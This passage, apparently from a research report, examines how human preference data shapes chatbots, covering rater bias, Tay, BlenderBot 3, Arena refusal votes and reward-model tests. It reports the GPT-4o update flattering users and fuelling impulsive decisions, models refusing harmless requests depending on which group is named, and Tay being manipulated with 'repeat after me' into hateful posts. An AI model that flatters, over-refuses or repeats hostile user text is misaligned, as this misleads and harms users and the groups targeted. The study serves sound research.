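A dataset's contents only roughly predict what a model learns from it. Revel and colleagues found that a reward model the OpenAssistant project had trained partly on Anthropic's dataset scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. They suspect that many of these pairs were ambiguous or badly labelled. In support, they report that where GPT-4-turbo's labels favoured one reply, they matched the crowdworkers' choices on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on the dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs that it had ranked wrongly both times.

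The comparison probably exaggerates the crowdworkers' mistakes. When one reply was helpful but harmful and the other was harmless but unhelpful, Revel and colleagues counted the helpful one as GPT-4-turbo's choice. A crowdworker who had been told to avoid harm would have been right to choose the harmless one.

A model can also learn to treat groups differently when no rater made a prejudiced choice. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 words that describe people's identities. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless portion, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful one. We would expect this when people try to provoke bigotry, because they mention its usual targets. But the training data then mentions some groups mostly in conversations where the model should refuse, and others mostly where it should help.

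To see what models learn from this, the researchers used DPO to train three older models, each with fewer than three billion parameters. They chose models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any caution to the dataset. They trained each model on the helpful portion alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that left out prompts containing any of the 50 identity words. They report that training on Anthropic's dataset can make models refuse harmless requests, and that the refusal rate can depend on which group is mentioned. A Muslim user might then be refused an answer that a Canadian user would get. This would be social bias even if the crowdworkers had always chosen the less harmful reply.

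These few thousand discriminatory replies could visibly affect one current assistant and not another, depending on choices that the dataset doesn't record. A larger model may already have learned to answer questions about Islam, and a developer may use the helpful pairs without the harmless ones or mix them with other data, as in RLHFlow. When Wang and colleagues trained their largest forum-trained model further on curated preference sets, its safety scores ended up close to those of a model that had not been trained on the forum votes.

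## What happened when systems learned from their users

People who label replies for a dataset rarely see the resulting model, but users of a live chatbot know that their messages may change it, and some will try to make it worse. Microsoft learned this from Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24 that it launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016.

### Tay

Microsoft advertised that its chatbot Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting that Hitler had been right and that feminists should die, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that if a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next.

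A chatbot can repeat text on command without learning from it, but Tay may have learned some of its users' language. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended up producing racially charged posts of its own. Microsoft's apology doesn't explain how Tay learned, and none of these accounts describes users choosing the better of two replies. Tay is therefore evidence about imitation and manipulation. A chatbot that imitates its users can pick up a slur it would never have produced by itself, whereas raters can only reward a slur that the model has already produced.

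Before launching Tay, Microsoft added filters, stress-tested the chatbot and ran extensive studies with diverse groups of users, but it still missed this attack. This is relevant to choosing raters because people who agree to take part in a company's study have little reason to sabotage its product, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what an open crowd will do.

### BlenderBot 3 and its users

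The best-documented case is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. The chatbot didn't learn during conversations. The team planned to collect what users wrote and clicked and train new versions on it in large batches, which left time to check the data first.

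*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployed chatbot whose users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on each of its messages. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "inappropriate". The paper reports more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, and analyses 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. Only 31% of users ever gave feedback, and they marked about one message in a thousand as inappropriate.

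Xu and colleagues describe about 30% of the participants as adversarial or toxic, but that figure depends heavily on the threshold they chose. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Conversations averaged 23 messages, so two flagged messages were usually enough. By this rule, 26% of conversations were adversarial. Lowering the threshold to 1% raises the share to 47%.

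The share also depended on who had heard about the chatbot. Before the launch, the team tried it on a small group of people who came through advertisements, and they were much less hostile. Press coverage then brought in visitors who wanted to argue about politics or talk about Meta's chief executive. Because the 30% comes from one much-publicised website, we can't use it to estimate how many people in general would give malicious feedback.

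Hostile users also gave a thumbs up less often, to 1.5% of the chatbot's messages compared with 2.6% in ordinary conversations. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the chatbot's messages but, at these rates, supplied only about 19% of the likes.

To check the quality of the clicks, Xu and colleagues hired crowdworkers, who completed an onboarding task and then judged a sample of the same messages. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of messages they judged good.

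| User's reaction to the message | All conversations | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No reaction | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Xu and colleagues learned less from a thumbs up than from a thumbs down, because crowdworkers also approved of most messages that users hadn't rated. Even in adversarial conversations, liked messages were somewhat better than unrated ones, and the researchers conclude that much of the feedback from hostile users was genuine. For example, a user trying to make a chatbot swear may still click thumbs down on a nonsensical reply.

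But we can't tell from this comparison whether hostile users rewarded cruelty. The crowdworkers rejected about a tenth of the liked messages, and the published figures don't separate the nasty ones from the merely dull or confused ones.

The 45.8% is hard to interpret too. Some users may have pressed "inappropriate" carelessly or for fun, which would fit the slightly higher figure in adversarial conversations. Others may have been right, since three crowdworkers with good hearing may see nothing wrong with a joke that a deaf user flags.

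### Training BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues then used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Their reward model predicted whether people would call an individual message good or bad. They trained several versions on different labels, which allows a rare direct comparison of an open crowd with selected judges.

The users supplied 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the crowdworkers supplied 22,928 labels. The team also tried discarding users as unreliable if their ratings too often disagreed with the predictions of a model trained on other ratings. They had developed this method in a companion study, which used simulated users and a benchmark called SafetyMix. The method can remove a few trolls from a decent crowd, but if most users shared a prejudice, it would tend to remove the users who didn't share it.

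| Labels used to train the reward model | Correct on good and bad messages | Correct on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users' clicks | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' clicks, unreliable users removed | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and the filtered clicks | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' clicks and existing safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

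The crowdworkers' labels were far more useful, label for label, than the users' clicks. In a separate check, a reward model trained on fewer than 2,000 of these labels was slightly more accurate than one trained on all the clicks. Adding the filtered clicks to the full set of crowdworkers' labels hardly changed accuracy on good and bad messages, and made the reward model a little worse at telling safe messages from unsafe ones.

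The comparison favours the crowdworkers in two ways, so it supports selecting the raters less strongly than it appears to. Xu and colleagues tested the reward models against crowdworkers' judgments of good and bad messages, which gave an advantage to a model trained on crowdworkers' labels. Also, the users rated only the chatbot's messages, about 1% of which were inappropriate, while the crowdworkers also rated messages that users had written and judged 10% of those inappropriate. The reward model may have learned more about nastiness from the crowdworkers' labels simply because they covered more of it.

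The team then trained the chatbot itself, comparing methods on a small version with three billion parameters. Training it to imitate users' messages lowered the share of its replies that the reward model rated good from 83% to 79%. Many people suppose Tay imitated its users in roughly this way, though users' messages are also a poor template for a chatbot for more ordinary reasons. Training the chatbot to produce more replies that the reward model rated good and fewer that it rated bad raised the share to 90%. Training with a reward model built from users' clicks alone worked nearly as well by this measure.

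None of this made the small chatbot safer. The team tested it on conversations with different levels of hostility, using an updated safety classifier to classify its replies. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% before training on feedback to 59.8% after. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model was rewarding many qualities besides safety, and that some of the replies it scored highly were unsafe.

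They solved the problem by adding examples that no rater had chosen. They replaced unsafe replies with a polite suggestion to talk about something else. They also trained the chatbot not to make this suggestion in harmless conversations, because otherwise it changed the subject constantly. Safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.6%, and the reward model still rated 90% of replies overall favorably. The substitute replies named a subject from the user's last message and called it sensitive. If that subject were Islam, the chatbot might learn to avoid ordinary questions from Muslims, the side effect that Chehbouni and colleagues feared from Anthropic's dataset.

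To train the full-sized, 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x, the team labelled the conversations with both the reward model and the updated safety classifier, and threw out positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The share they called inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

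The improvement in quality is convincing, since it grew with each round. The safety result is weaker than it looks, because all 213 conversations in this test began safely. The team also tested both chatbots with the public. Across 957 conversations in total, users marked 0.07% of BlenderBot 3x's messages as inappropriate, against 0.15% for its predecessor, which is probably about a dozen messages for the two combined.

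Meta let anyone talk to the chatbot, but gave a selected group of judges, and classifiers trained partly on their labels, much of the control over what it should learn from those conversations. The public's messages still helped improve the safety classifier. BlenderBot 3's original classifier, trained mainly on text by crowdworkers, scored 51 out of 100 on the deployment data, using a measure that counts both missed insults and false alarms. The new classifier, trained on labelled messages from the deployment, scored 98. The old classifier was at a disadvantage because it had been running on the website throughout, so the test included messages it had already missed. Even so, real users had found insults and provocations that it didn't recognise.

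### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

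A few days later, the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of each user, and included fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' liking for agreeable replies had probably made the flattery worse.

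Before a release, OpenAI asks experienced model designers to spend time talking to the new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly named flattery as the problem. The automatic tests looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage. Users who tried the update in a small experiment liked it. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the designers' unease and released the update.

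The designers only just did better than the clicks, and they were testing a finished model rather than supplying the preferences that trained it. We don't know what model their judgements would have produced as training data, so this result doesn't establish that selected judges are better than the crowd.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model. It promised to test for flattery before future releases, to delay a release over personality problems even if users liked the model, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

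In this case, ordinary users acting without malice or coordination may have helped push a leading model in a direction that its developer thought harmful. OpenAI reported that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, all of which can hurt people. But neither account mentions replies that demeaned anyone, so the case doesn't show that users made the model cruel.

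Flattery could still lead to prejudice, since a man who despises his Polish neighbours might well give a thumbs up to a chatbot that agrees with him. The user gives the rating, and he has good reason to object to being insulted but may not care about an insult to somebody else. So we might expect this kind of feedback to protect users from cruelty much better than it protects the people they talk about. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence either way.

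### Votes against refusals

Votes by Arena's visitors provide some evidence of how users respond when a chatbot refuses a request. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined 49,938 of these votes. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier that matched hand labels 88% of the time, and used it to sort all the replies by whether the model had refused and why.

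Ordinary replies won 36% of their contests, and many of the rest were ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% overall and only 4% against ordinary replies. Visitors chose refusals more often, 16% of the time, when the model refused because it couldn't do the task, for instance because it had no access to today's gold price.

Excluding ties, ethical refusals lost about 86% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they would score 1.85 points below their opponents, a wider gap than the invented fair-minded raters put between kindness and mockery. Training on these votes without any other safeguard would strongly encourage a model to do whatever it was asked.

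But people who voted against a refusal didn't necessarily want something harmful. Many of the requests were for things like dark humour or help with cheating in a video game, and refusals did better when the request was clearly illegal or otherwise sensitive. Replies that raised an ethical concern and then helped won 38% of the time, slightly more than ordinary replies, so visitors seemed to accept a warning as long as they also got help.

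Experiments support this. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to judge replies to potentially harmful requests, and found that a person's actual motive made almost no difference to how they felt about a refusal. Giving general information without the dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were even less satisfied with refusals than with answers the chatbot had made up. Explaining the refusal helped, but people who were refused were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who weren't.

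It is also hard to judge the public's taste for cruelty from Arena's votes, because the voter is the person who made the request. If someone asks for a poem ridiculing a disabled classmate, and one model writes it while the other refuses, the person who wanted the poem picks the winner. People who would have been appalled by it don't vote on it. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, therefore model the decision to make a risky request together with the choice between replies. A developer could also show the same two replies to raters who hadn't asked for the poem, and the refusal might then win.

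The developer could also ask a language model to judge. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares AI judges with Arena's voters on refusals of this kind. If the two differ, the balance between AI and human labels in a mix such as RLHFlow would affect how readily a model refuses.

### Finding a comparison in old conversations

The record of a single deployment can prove that something is possible, as Tay's did, or show how often it happened, as BlenderBot 3's did, but it can't show what would have happened with other users or other training. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by training the same update with and without them, but neither of its accounts of the update reports doing so. Arena provides a better comparison because both models answer the same request. However, a model that refuses more often may also write worse,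 so votes against it may not be due to its refusals alone.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, approximated an experiment by using the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. Because of this, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes grant one that is almost identical. Kireyev searched two large public collections of conversations, covering 15 models, for such cases and checked whether the user sent another message afterwards. Any difference between users who were refused and users who were not should be due mainly to the refusal.

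Kireyev obtained 13 reasonably precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The method assumes that the matched requests are alike in every way that matters. If the matching misses a phrase that one user added to trick the model, that user may be both more likely to get a refusal and more determined to continue. Continuing also isn't a sign of approval. Kireyev attributes one result, in which refusals seemed to keep people talking, to users who tried the same request again.

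Kireyev suggests applying this method to other features of replies besides refusals that vary by chance, such as length. If a model only sometimes mocks a user's stammer, the same comparison could show whether people reward the mockery with a thumbs up. Finding out what the model learns from those ratings would still require training it twice, each time on feedback from different people.

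## How raters differ in what they call harmful

Selecting raters helps only if people differ in what they find harmful and a developer can predict who will judge which way. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people to score single texts, so their results are indirect evidence of how the same people would choose between two replies.

### Attitudes towards race and speech

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short online posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five were harmless posts with swear words, including a complaint about mosquito bites. Participants rated how offensive and racist each post was, then answered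 questions about seven of their own attitudes. The researchers measured racist beliefs with items from the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire about denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. They also asked whether offensive speech should be unrestricted, whether hate speech harms its targets, and whether there is one correct way to use English.

The table shows how well each characteristic predicted a rater's average offensiveness score for the five anti-Black posts. The percentages come from squaring the published correlations, after converting the gaps for gender and race into correlations.

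| Characteristic of the rater | Rated anti-Black posts as | Share of variation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | less offensive | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | more offensive | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | less offensive | 16% |
| Altruism | more offensive | 14% |
| Conservative politics | less offensive | 14% |
| Empathy | more offensive | 8% |
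| Traditionalism | less offensive | 4% |
| Belief in one correct English | less offensive | 2% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | more offensive | 2% |
| Being Black rather than white | more offensive | 1% |

The percentages overlap and can't be added up, because people who hold one of these attitudes often hold others. Still, raters' beliefs about race predicted their scores far better than their own race did. Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59.

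Even the best predictor would screen applicants imprecisely. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, rejecting the half of applicants with the most racist beliefs would exclude about 67% of the more lenient half of raters and 33% of the stricter half. The invented test for people who mock a stammer did much better, rejecting 80% of the prejudiced applicants and 5% of the fair-minded ones. Sap's participants also had no reason to hide their views, whereas a job applicant can probably guess which answer the employer wants to a question about racial inequality.

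In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Those with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. The results were less clear, perhaps partly because the researchers now used a single question to measure each attitude.

### Lenient about racism, strict about dialect

The raters who were most lenient about racism were not lenient about everything, so adjusting for a rater's general leniency may not correct their ratings. In the first study, people with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the harmless posts in African American English racist. The correlation was only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts.

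The second study used 270 posts in the dialect, some containing swearing or slurs, and found clearer differences. Conservative raters found the posts more offensive and more racist. Raters who favoured unrestricted offensive speech also rated them as more racist, although in the first study raters with that attitude tended to see less racism in anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues suggest that some raters associated the dialect with Black people and treated any reference to race as racist.

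Traditional values were the best predictor of taking offence at harmless swearing, with a correlation of 0.25, and raters who held them were also more likely to find Black users' dialect offensive. A test that admits whoever flags the most posts as offensive could therefore choose the wrong people. A chatbot trained on their choices might learn to avoid that dialect while still tolerating politely worded insults.

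Recruiting people with liberal views may not solve this either. Sap and colleagues note that earlier teams gave raters detailed definitions of hate speech, and some deliberately hired liberal crowdworkers, but researchers still found bias against African American English in some of the resulting datasets. Even a fair-minded rater who doesn't know the dialect can mistake a friendly word for an insult.

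Raters' attitudes may also affect the classifiers that researchers use to measure toxicity. On anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective, a widely used classifier, correlated 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people with weaker ones. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues describe this analysis as a pilot. If the difference is real, a test based on such a classifier could overlook some of the same prejudice that prejudiced raters do.

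### How much depends on the group, and how much on the text

Developers can record a rater's age or country more easily than an attitude. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) was designed to show how demographic groups differ when they judge a chatbot's safety. *SimBench* (2025) describes a version with 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason. In one conversation the person says they are fine, and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Some readers will find this reply considerate and others cold.

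Each question received an average of about 72 answers, and each rater judged roughly 400 conversations. That is enough to distinguish someone who is consistently lenient about one subject from someone who clicks at random. The data are less useful for comparing countries on a single conversation. With about 36 raters from each country and opinion evenly divided, a gap of less than 23 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Comparisons across many conversations are more precise.

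According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the DICES dataset treats differences of opinion as diversity rather than bias. This makes sense when an Indian and an American disagree about whether a reply is rude, but less sense when one rater enjoys an insult and the other is its target. The ratings alone may not be enough to tell which kind of disagreement occurred.

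Average differences between groups vary a lot from one study to another. Ali and colleagues found a clear difference between men and women, but Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found hardly any differences. Their 550 raters made about 23,000 judgements on 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit the fear to a team facing layoffs. Ten people judged each dilemma. Women chose the more empathetic option 41% of the time and men 43%, while raters in England and the United States both chose it 42% of the time. The widest gap between sizeable groups on any of the four traits studied was six percentage points. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose empathy 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

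This is useful evidence against assuming that a demographic quota will change the feedback, but it has limits. The dilemmas concern advice rather than insults, most of the raters were American or British, and the published breakdown covers neither race nor politics. Averages can also hide disagreements that cancel out. If men favoured empathy towards colleagues and women favoured it towards relatives, both groups could choose it 42% of the time and still disagree about many of the dilemmas.

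Harm ratings usually depend more on the text than on who reads it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the harm judgements in PluriHarms, which use a scale from 0 to 100. Raters gave an average score of 6 to a question about which degrees executives at Goldman Sachs hold, and 86 to a question about what makes children under 12 trust a stranger online. By comparison, the gap between Black and white raters in Sap's first study was about 6% of the scale. The comparison is rough because the studies are different and the PluriHarms prompts were chosen to range from harmless to dangerous.

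For many preference pairs, it makes little difference who judges them. If one reply explains how to win a child's trust for bad purposes and the other refuses, most people will choose the refusal. Selecting raters matters more when opinion is divided, or when a reply touches on an attitude, such as racial resentment, that varies widely among people of the same age, sex and country.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

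A screening test predicts a rater's later choices only if the rater would make roughly the same choices next week. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes contradict themselves, even about simple things. One PRISM participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an ordinary greeting three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater probably had no real opinion in 25 of these, mostly greetings and factual answers. The researchers chose all 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases don't show how common such conflicts are.

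PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, and raters scored the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The figure was 5% for the pair about Goldman Sachs and 24% for a pair asking how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one rater scored one version 100 and the other 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters as a group scored the two reactor prompts 15 points apart, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

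To compare raters, Ghafouri and colleagues used a broader measure. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores, which measures how spread out they are. They then divided it by the variance they would expect from an equally large random selection of that person's scores:

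inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random selection

To measure how consistently a rater scores prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divide the variance of their scores within that theme by the variance of a random selection of scores. A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores for privacy prompts are no more alike than scores picked at random. If the variance is 200 within the theme and 800 in the random selection, the ratio is 0.25, which counts as consistent. Most raters had average ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

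Inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, which fits the gap of about 13 points between the more and less consistent halves. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure for changed verdicts therefore shows how much a small panel's verdicts depend on who is on it.

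It doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, because nobody had an independent answer to whether each prompt was harmful. Raters can be consistent and still be wrong, since someone who reliably approves of racist requests would score well on consistency.

The measure could also penalise careful raters, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose one theme includes a question about where a bank's chief executive went to college and a request for schoolchildren's personal details. A rater who scores both at 90 looks consistent, while one who scores them 5 and 90 looks erratic. Dividing by the rater's overall variance doesn't remove this problem. Some of the extra strictness of "consistent" raters might therefore come from people who condemn everything on a sensitive subject, and a developer who kept only "consistent" raters could produce an overcautious chatbot.

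Raters' inconsistency depends more on the theme of the prompt than on who is rating it. Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the inconsistency ratios. Of the variation that raters' recorded traits did not explain, differences between themes accounted for about half, and stable differences between raters for only about a ninth. The same rater may be consistent about violence and inconsistent about privacy. Dismissing unreliable raters is therefore a poor remedy, and clearer instructions on the difficult themes might work better.

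### Distressing work

A rater's judgement might also change during the job. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who work under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse and suicide, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. Raters could encounter this material during preference work itself, or carry the strain over from labelling harmful content.

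The effect could be small for each rater and still matter. In the proposal's illustration, raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, so that reply's share of wins rises by three percentage points. If its share started at 50%, its score moves 0.12 points ahead, and with the penalty β at 0.1, ideal training would multiply its odds by about 3.3.

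Shared working conditions would make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots' replies.

This is a hypothesis, with only circumstantial evidence so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of content moderators and safety labellers who repeatedly saw violent material, worked at high speed on insecure contracts and had little psychological support. They acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who rank replies. It is also unclear how often the same workers do both jobs.

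The most direct of their five predictions is that raters prefer unconditional approval more strongly as they see more distressing material. Testing it requires companies' records of who rated what and when. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

Outsiders could still look for the predicted pattern in finished models. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, split equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures how quickly and how strongly each reply approves of the user. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. Finding the pattern would not show that strained raters had caused it, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one of those stages, and a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose. The hypothesis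 also predicts that strained raters reward comfort, so it would help explain flattery more than cruelty.

### What a screening test could catch

A developer would learn more from an applicant's judgements than from the applicant's age, sex or political opinions. Suppose applicants judge ten pairs of replies about people who stammer, and pass if they choose the kind reply at least six times. In the invented example described earlier, fair-minded raters choose the kind reply 80% of the time and prejudiced raters 10%, so about 97% of the fair-minded applicants would pass and almost none of the prejudiced ones. The test only works if applicants answer as they would on the job.

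Developers can partly get around this by continuing to check raters after hiring, when they can't tell which items are checks. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items would reveal random clicking and might reveal a change in someone's judgement over a long shift, but a rater with a settled prejudice would give the same answer both times. To detect that prejudice, developers need hidden items for which they already know the better reply.

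A test's items determine which prejudices it can detect. Polite racist remarks would help identify raters who tolerate racism, but the developer would also need harmless posts in African American English to identify those who mistake a dialect for abuse. An applicant who does well on both may still find jokes about disabled people funny, which the developer won't learn unless the test includes some.

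## What tests of reward models and trained models reveal

A developer can test a reward model much as they would test an applicant for a rating job. They compare the model's scores for two replies that differ in one respect, such as the religion of the person being mocked. An applicant may guess the expected answers, but a reward model scores a reply the same way in a test as in training. A gap between the scores therefore shows what training would encourage, but not what caused the gap. It may come from the raters, or from internet text, because developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model that first learned from such text.

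### Names of groups

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For some models, that meant about 256,000 words and word fragments. "Love" and "freedom" scored high. The lowest-scoring answers included slurs and words for violence, as we would hope, but also "homosexuals" in one model and "blacks" in another.

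The researchers then compared the models with visitors to EloEverything, a website where anyone can pick which of two things they "rank higher". There, 12,515 people had made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 things, from gravity to sliced bread. The crowd ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models, which were trained partly to reward harmless replies, ranked the term 6,591st on average. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words.

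Christian and colleagues suspect that the harmlessness data caused this. If raters mostly see the word "Jews" in antisemitic replies and rightly reject them, a reward model may learn to penalize the word itself. The team didn't test this explanation, but it fits Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless portion of Anthropic's dataset. In one small model, "Jews" also appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest thing" and the "worst thing", which looks more like a penalty on the word than a negative judgment of the group. Kinder raters wouldn't prevent this, because the dataset would need more pairs in which the better reply names the group.

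### Survey answers and stereotypes

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle turned the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that the Bradley-Terry model uses. These percentages can then be compared with the answers of any group of people:

match = average over all questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of answers / largest possible distance)

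When the answers have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all", the distance depends on how many people would have to change their answers and by how many steps. Suppose a question has four answers, and the reward model's percentages are 70, 20, 10 and 0, while a group's are 40, 30, 20 and 10. Turning one set of percentages into the other takes an average of 0.6 steps per person out of a possible 3, so the match is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8.

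How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On questions from PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of demographic groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. On a set of American survey questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. The rankings agreed most for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less for levels of education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3). Overall, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, although the education result depends more on the model.

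Unlike questions of opinion, the stereotype tests have right answers. One of them, BBQ, includes a passage about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown", unless the passage adds that the Christian confessed. Elle treated the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Three models did fairly well, two leaned towards stereotypes, and two leaned towards "unknown". All of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

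A good result on one test didn't guarantee a good result on another. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, but it consistently scored stereotypes above their opposites on StereoSet. One of the choices in StereoSet is whether an Arab man is a pacifist or a terrorist. UltraRM comes from the project behind UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, so we can't simply blame human raters for its stereotypes.

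Elle also tried to bring reward models closer to a group's opinions by adding a description of a person to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of the group, or adding a survey question that revealed the group. None of these worked reliably, and most models matched the group's opinions better without them. On StereoSet, the added text made two models more likely to favour stereotypes and one less likely. Most of these results date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

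### Opinions before and after feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, had developed this measure of the match and applied it to language models themselves. They put 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the probability the models gave each answer with how often people in 60 American groups chose it. The table shows results for four of the groups and a model from each company before and after training on human feedback.

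| Group | OpenAI, before | OpenAI, after | AI21, before | AI21, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

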